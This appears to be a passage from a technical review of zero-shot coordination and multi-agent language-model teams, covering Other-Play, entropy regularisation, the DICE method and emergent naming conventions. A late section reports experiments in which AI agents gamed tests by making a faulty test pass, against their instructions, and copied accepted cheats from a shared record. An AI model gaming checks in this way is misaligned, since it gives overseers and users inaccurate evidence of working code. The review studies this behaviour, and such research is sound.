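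Other-Play assumes that the designers know the game's symmetries and that the partner's designers used the same method. It wouldn't fix a mismatch between A and B in the original A/B game, because the two conventions give different rewards and no relabelling swaps them. If both gave a reward of 1, every strategy would get an Other-Play score of 0.5, so the method would give no reason to prefer any of them. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can also leave designers with several equally good but incompatible solutions. Adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this formally, but they point out that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

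A strong entropy bonus can remove arbitrary conventions without a list of the game's symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that above some entropy weight, exact policy gradient leads to the same joint strategy from every starting point. They also proved that this strategy treats symmetric options alike. The one-state A/B game also has a single equilibrium at high temperatures. Their proof covers smooth, exact updates, but not the noisy steps of actual training.

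In two-player Hanabi, raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. After training, the agents chose their most likely action to avoid random errors. This method relies on the partner having trained similarly. Agents with different entropy weights worked well together only if both weights were high and close to each other.

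The method can also rule out good strategies. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can show it to Bob for a reward of −8, after which he earns 10 for naming it correctly, or she can take a reward of 1 and stop. Showing the animal is better, since the total is 2 if Bob names it correctly. But at a high entropy weight, Bob sometimes guesses wrongly even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to stop. At a low weight, the agents invent a private code that a stranger can't read. No entropy weight that removed the code led to the better strategy. In the card game Yokai, the weight needed to close the gap between self-play and cross-play was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

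### How much cross-play between seeds proves

Most researchers test cross-play with one program and several random seeds, although independent developers would each write their own. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues built 22 implementations of Other-Play for the game Yokai, varying details such as the network architecture and the learning-rate schedule. They kept the 11 that played well enough with their own partners. Agents from the same implementation scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85. Different seeds were therefore a good substitute for different implementations, at least for this method and game.

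They are a poor substitute for partners trained by a different method. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that human players use:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
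|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Policy gradient, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

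High-entropy training produced almost perfect cross-play between seeds, but these agents did worse with the human-trained bots than the low-entropy agents did. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past actions as if a fixed reference strategy had produced them. This helped with the human-trained bots but hardly at all with the Will-Hanabi bot, whose hints follow different conventions.

The last three rows use language models that write a strategy as a computer program. A model has two hours to write the program and improve it by testing it in self-play, and the program then plays without the model. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play while also rewarding it for matching the program's actions. The network scored slightly higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot scores with itself (21.05).

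The programs also achieved the best cross-play scores in two games where earlier methods had done poorly. In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where agents have to form a convention during play, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with others. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218, respectively.

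The versions given the Hanabi conventions assume the partner follows them too. Without such instructions, the programs assume only that the partner was also built to work with strangers, but they may benefit from what the language models learned in training. Chirra and colleagues think memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts but still beat every earlier method in their comparison.

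### Adapting to any competent partner

In ad hoc teamwork, one agent must adapt to competent teammates it doesn't know, who may not have been designed to work with strangers. Designers usually train the agent with a varied population of partners, assuming that the real partner will resemble some of them. *ROTATE* (2025) alternates between generating competent partners with whom the agent does much worse than it could and training the agent with all the partners generated so far.

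A raw score can mislead, because a weak partner limits what any agent can achieve. *JaxAHT* (2026) therefore divides each score by an estimate of the best possible score with that partner. In the A/B game, a score of 0.6 with a partner who always chooses B would count as 100%. It also compared methods using equal amounts of compute in Hanabi, Overcooked and a foraging game, and no method was consistently best. Explicit models of the partner helped mainly when the partners had distinct roles. Estimating the best possible score by training a new agent with each partner often gave too low a value, which would make the percentages too high.

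Agents that adapt using their recent history, without changing their parameters, could in principle avoid the long memory of fictitious play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods in Overcooked V2. The agents learned from records of play with partners trained by reinforcement learning, then played with partners that followed hand-written rules. The agents often did worse than random baselines and did not clearly improve as they gained experience with a partner.

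Even this test was easier than playing with a changing team, because each partner kept the same strategy throughout. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that most work on ad hoc teamwork uses partners that follow simple rules or have stopped learning. Evidence about people is also scarce. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict coordination with humans, and its own study with 100 participants was still being planned. An auditor who expects partners to change should therefore swap or retrain a partner partway through a run and count the steps until the team's reward recovers.

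## Applying the checks to teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents can work as a team by writing messages, calling tools and editing files. The convergence theorem doesn't cover such a team in its usual form, because the models don't learn while they work. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and their behaviour changes only when the text they read changes. Most of the other assumptions also fit loosely or not at all:

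| Assumption | In a typical language-model team | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens | True but useless |
| Every state keeps recurring | A transcript only gets longer, so the same one never recurs within a run | No |
| Agents see everyone's past actions | They see posted messages, but often not private reasoning or tool calls | Partly |
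| Equal expected rewards | The designers can compute one team score, but a frozen model doesn't adjust to it | Partly |
| Agents follow the learning rule | The models react to text and keep no running averages | No |

A designer could group situations into a few broad states, such as "tests passing" and "tests failing". These states would recur, but what happens next would also depend on details the grouping leaves out, such as how the code is organised, so the game would have a hidden state.

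Setting a language model's temperature to 0.1 isn't the same as setting τ = 0.1 in the logit response. Language models usually pick each token with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), which has the same form as the logit response, but the scores come from training and don't estimate payoffs against the partners' past actions.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. To test whether it adapts as smooth fictitious play would, an auditor can show it the same record in a different order. The model's response should stay the same, because smooth fictitious play depends only on how often each action was played.

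For an ordinary team of language-model agents, "equilibrium" and "convention" are analogies. The terms apply literally if a small controller program chooses among a few working methods for each agent, counts the choices and applies the learning rule. In that setup, the language models only carry out the chosen methods, so they are part of the environment, and the variation in their work is reward noise.

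### DICE and the choice of convention

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct application. It argues that language-model teams are unstable because nothing selects among several workable conventions. One agent might split a problem into parts while another expects a debate. Either approach could work if every agent used it, but a mixture fails. More communication doesn't necessarily help, because it changes what the agents know without settling which convention to use.

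Their model is a game with private histories and a public stream. At each step the agents act simultaneously, and their joint action determines what appears in the stream, such as a chat message or a judge's feedback. Each agent receives a private observation and its own reward. It chooses its next action based on its private history and the public stream, without directly seeing the state or the others' actions. An agent therefore couldn't run smooth fictitious play unless the stream revealed every action.

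The agents' target is an equilibrium in which each one gives a logit response with its own temperature:

$$\pi_i(a\mid h_i)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q_i(h_i,a)}{\alpha_i(h_i)}\right).$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history, $Q_i$ is its expected discounted reward from action $a$ onwards, and $\alpha_i$ is its temperature, which can vary with the history. Xie and colleagues call this a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium. They don't multiply rewards by 1−γ, so α corresponds to the effective weight τ/(1−γ). Their $Q_i$ also leaves out future entropy bonuses, which Baudin and Laraki include in their continuation payoffs. The two kinds of equilibrium therefore agree in one-step tasks but generally not in longer ones.

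### When the equilibrium is unique

The equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature, $\alpha_{\min}$, exceeds a coupling constant $L_c$. This constant measures how strongly the agents' changes of strategy reinforce one another. It is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_i\left\langle\nabla_i U_i(\pi)-\nabla_i U_i(\pi'),\,\pi_i-\pi_i'\right\rangle\le L_c\,\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert^2$$

holds for every two combinations of strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward and $\nabla_i$ its gradient in that agent's own probabilities.

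If both agents in the one-state A/B game raise their probability of A by $d$, the advantage of A over B rises by $1.6d$ for each agent, so the left-hand side is $2\times1.6d^2=3.2d^2$. Each agent's total change in probability is $2d$, and the squared distance is the sum of the squares of these changes, $2\times(2d)^2=8d^2$. The ratio gives $L_c=0.4$, the same threshold that guaranteed a single equilibrium in this game earlier.

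Xie and colleagues write that a game with $L_c=0$ is fully cooperative, but a fully cooperative game can have a nonzero $L_c$, as the A/B game shows. They tested the A/B game with a reward of 0.7 when both agents choose B, which gives $L_c=0.425$. They found three equilibria at low temperatures and only one at temperatures above about 0.26.

Under further smoothness assumptions, they proved that each exact update shrinks the distance to the unique equilibrium by at least a constant factor. The updates are a form of mirror descent, which moves each agent's probabilities towards better actions while penalising large changes.

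### Two algorithms

Both algorithms normally use one coordinator and three executors. The coordinator sends the executors a message of at most 70 tokens, each executor writes an answer independently, and the coordinator combines the answers.

DICE-PC leaves the language models frozen. For each executor, a small learned program estimates the value of each setting on a short list, such as the sampling temperature and whether the model may use tools, and picks one by the logit formula. It then uses the rewards to improve its estimates. This is close to the controller described above, but it uses neural networks instead of counts of the partners' actions.

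DICE-FT changes the language models themselves by training a small set of added weights. For each prompt, the team produces eight joint attempts, and training makes tokens from the better attempts more likely. The training objective also includes an entropy bonus and limits the size of each change. The bonus has a coefficient of 0.1 where a reference model is uncertain about the next token and 0.01 elsewhere. After training, the agents are frozen again.

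### What the reported gains measure

The evaluation covers eleven benchmarks in reasoning, planning, information gathering and interactive coordination. The headline gains are averages over six of them: two sets of AIME competition problems, MATH-500, two sets of logic puzzles and PlanBench. DICE-PC improved average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and DICE-FT by 8.5, each measured against a different baseline.

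DICE-PC's gain is measured against the best prompting method for 4-billion-parameter models, chosen separately for each benchmark. On five of the six benchmarks, the best method was to give a single model a few worked examples. The gain falls to 2.6 points against a single 14-billion-parameter model using a majority vote over 64 attempts.

A set of controls separates the effect of learned coordination from the effects of more agents and more attempts:

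| Set-up | Average accuracy on the six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 76.4 |
| One model, best of several attempts | 77.9 |
| Three agents with fixed settings, one attempt | 78.5 |
| Three agents with fixed settings, best of eight | 79.4 |
| DICE-PC, one attempt | 79.8 |
| DICE-PC, best of eight | 81.2 |

Learning which settings to use therefore adds 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with eight. Most of the advantage over a single model comes from having three agents and choosing among several attempts.

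DICE-FT's gain over its baseline, three fine-tuned models that debate before a judge, is larger than DICE-PC's gain over its own. Most of DICE-FT's gain comes from the two AIME benchmarks, where accuracy rose by 17.9 and 16.0 points, compared with 3.0 to 7.3 points on the others. But DICE-FT scored below DICE-PC on all six benchmarks, so its gain is larger because its baseline was weaker. The deployment advice contradicts these scores by giving DICE-FT an average advantage of 4.2 points over DICE-PC.

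The results on interactive tasks support the diagnosis more, because the agents have to coordinate in those tasks. In Hanabi, DICE-FT with 32-billion-parameter models scored 22.8 out of 25, while a debate among 235-billion-parameter models scored 18.6. In an escape game, DICE-FT with 8-billion-parameter models succeeded 80% of the time in 3.9 turns on average, compared with 70% in 4.8 turns for debating models of the same size.

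### Whether the condition holds in practice

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can be conservative for language models, and treat it "primarily as a design principle". For example, their simplest sufficient condition requires a temperature above 10,100 for two agents with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step. At that temperature, a difference of 100 in total reward would change the odds between two actions by only 1%. The condition based on $L_c$ is less demanding, but calculating $L_c$ for the large reasoning and planning benchmarks required too much computation.

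In a text version of Hanabi, where two frozen models learned only through a small added network, direct estimates of the margin $\alpha_{\min}-L_c$ became positive after about 20 training rounds and settled at 0.074. This number is hard to reconcile with the listed temperatures. $L_c$ can't be negative, because the left-hand side of its definition is zero when one agent changes its strategy at a single point in the game. With a minimum temperature $\alpha_{\min}$ of 0.01, the margin can't exceed 0.01. Either the experiment used other temperatures or the estimate measured something else.

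On the larger benchmarks, Xie and colleagues tracked how far the models' output probabilities drifted, both within each update and from the original model. They acknowledge that low drift doesn't prove the equilibrium is unique. They stopped training when the average gain from changing one agent's action, as estimated from the learned values, fell below 0.1. Like the Nash gap, this measure can be low even when a better convention exists.

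### A unique equilibrium can be a poor one

The theory also bounds total regret, but it measures regret against the regularised equilibrium, not the joint optimum. In the A/B game with α = 0.45, just above the threshold, the only equilibrium earns 0.72 instead of 1. In the version with two interchangeable kinds of B, $L_c$ is still 0.4, but in the only equilibrium each agent chooses A 23% of the time and the team earns 0.41. A team that reached this equilibrium would have no further regret by this measure. Near-duplicate settings on DICE-PC's short lists could lower the equilibrium reward in the same way.

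The text-Hanabi experiments show a similar trade-off. Removing the entropy term lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3, so some regularisation helped. But multiplying all the temperatures by four raised the reported margin to 0.118 and lowered the score to 15.4.

TravelPlanner is a more practical example, in which agents have to plan a trip that satisfies every constraint. In the two-stage version, DICE-FT had a pass rate of 7.1%, compared with 4.3% for another fine-tuned team of the same size. It typically failed because its agents had settled on a consistent approach that satisfied common-sense constraints but broke hard ones.

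A team's score that holds steady with unfamiliar partners isn't necessarily high. In the cooking game Overcooked, DICE-FT with 8-billion-parameter models scored 114.4 in self-play and 114.9 in cross-play. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell much more when its partner changed, but was still higher, at 144.0 in cross-play.

### Failures that have nothing to do with conventions

Research on ordinary language-model teams suggests that choosing a convention is only part of the problem. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular frameworks, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

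Xie and colleagues cite this work as evidence that teams are sensitive to prompts and to the order in which agents act, but neither is among the 14 kinds. A team can also fail while its members agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found substantive evidence, and the team still reported a confident probability. The pipeline needed an agent or program to check the evidence, and a higher temperature wouldn't fix the problem.

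Such failures are easy to miss. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for language-model teams, failed runs often finish without an error signal, and language models used to judge the results can give conflicting accounts of what went wrong. An auditor therefore can't count a run as successful just because it finished.

### Conventions that come from training

Frozen models can nevertheless settle on a shared convention. In the experiments of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models played a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list. Populations settled on one name without central direction. With two names available, the winners over 40 runs were:

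| Names available | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 |
| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |

If the names were equally attractive, each would win about half the runs. The result for F and J is compatible with this, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven about 27% of the time, but the other three results are not. The models share a preference for certain names, presumably from training, and their interactions can turn this preference into a convention that wins every time.

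This makes restarts a weaker test, because restarted copies of the same language model may repeat the same bias. Forty runs that end on M don't show that M is better than Q, or that Q wouldn't work. To find out, the auditor would have to instruct the agents to use Q and compare the scores. In the experiments, a group of agents that always used Q could overturn M, but only if it was large enough.

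A shared bias can help copies of one model coordinate without practice, but it may not help a mixed team. When choosing among ten names, Llama 3 and 3.1 showed significant preferences, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up behaviour that breaks their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially for the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

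Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and labelled it accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up traced the increase to a sentence explaining how acceptance worked. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

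Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the record. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A second language model that reviewed the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

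In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. With one cheater planted at the start, 11% of agents cheated in the first round and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

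Calling the cheat a convention is only an analogy. Agents on a convention do well because their partners follow it too, whereas a cheat passes the faulty test whatever the teammates do. GPT-4.1 also changed its behavior faster than smooth fictitious play would. A single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while in smooth fictitious play one new observation after a hundred changes a frequency by less than 1%.

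The results mean that an auditor who tests each agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. The shared record is also part of the state, because an agent with the same instructions and weights produced very different work depending on the record. A controller that ignored the record would therefore be averaging rewards from different situations. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.

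### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose a planner divides up a programming task, a coder writes the program and a tester checks it. All three receive the same score, the fraction of hidden tests the program passes. A controller picks one of two working methods for each agent, tests first or code first. The average score is 0.8 if all three use tests first, 0.6 if all use code first and 0.3 if they mix the methods. The checks give these verdicts:

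1. Shared objective: passes. One program computes the score and sends it to all three. If the tester instead earned a point for every bug it found, the team would fail this check. The designers still have to make sure that the hidden tests measure what users need.

2. Learning rule: fails for the language models alone, but passes if the controller uses smooth fictitious play. The game then has one state and eight combinations of methods. The controller must draw tasks from the same distribution throughout and clear the shared record after each one, so that old work doesn't change the results.

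3. Temperature: τ = 0.05 is acceptable if the team tries every combination first. A team settled on tests first would then earn almost exactly 0.8. A team settled on code first would try tests first together only about once in 60 million tasks. Raising τ to 0.13 would remove the worse convention, but random choices would lower the score of the better one to 0.76.

4. Quality of the outcome: not guaranteed, but easy to test. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, running each combination on 100 tasks gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference between two averages, so a gap of 0.2 should be clear. After these 800 tasks, the designers could simply prescribe the best combination. The learning rule would then add little.

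5. Time: no useful guarantee. After 1,000 code-first tasks, the designers would have to prescribe tests first for about 775 tasks before the controller preferred it for every agent. At ten minutes per task, that takes more than five days. Resetting the counts takes no time.

6. Hidden actions and states: passes for the controller's own choices, because it records every method. It can't see whether the coder has secretly written code for particular tests. Differences in difficulty do no harm if the controller draws tasks at random and ignores difficulty when it picks methods. If the planner could choose its own method after privately judging the difficulty, the theorem would no longer apply directly.

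7. Changing co-players: passes only while the models stay the same. If a provider updates the model behind the coder, all eight average scores may change, so the controller has to discard its reward averages as well as its counts.
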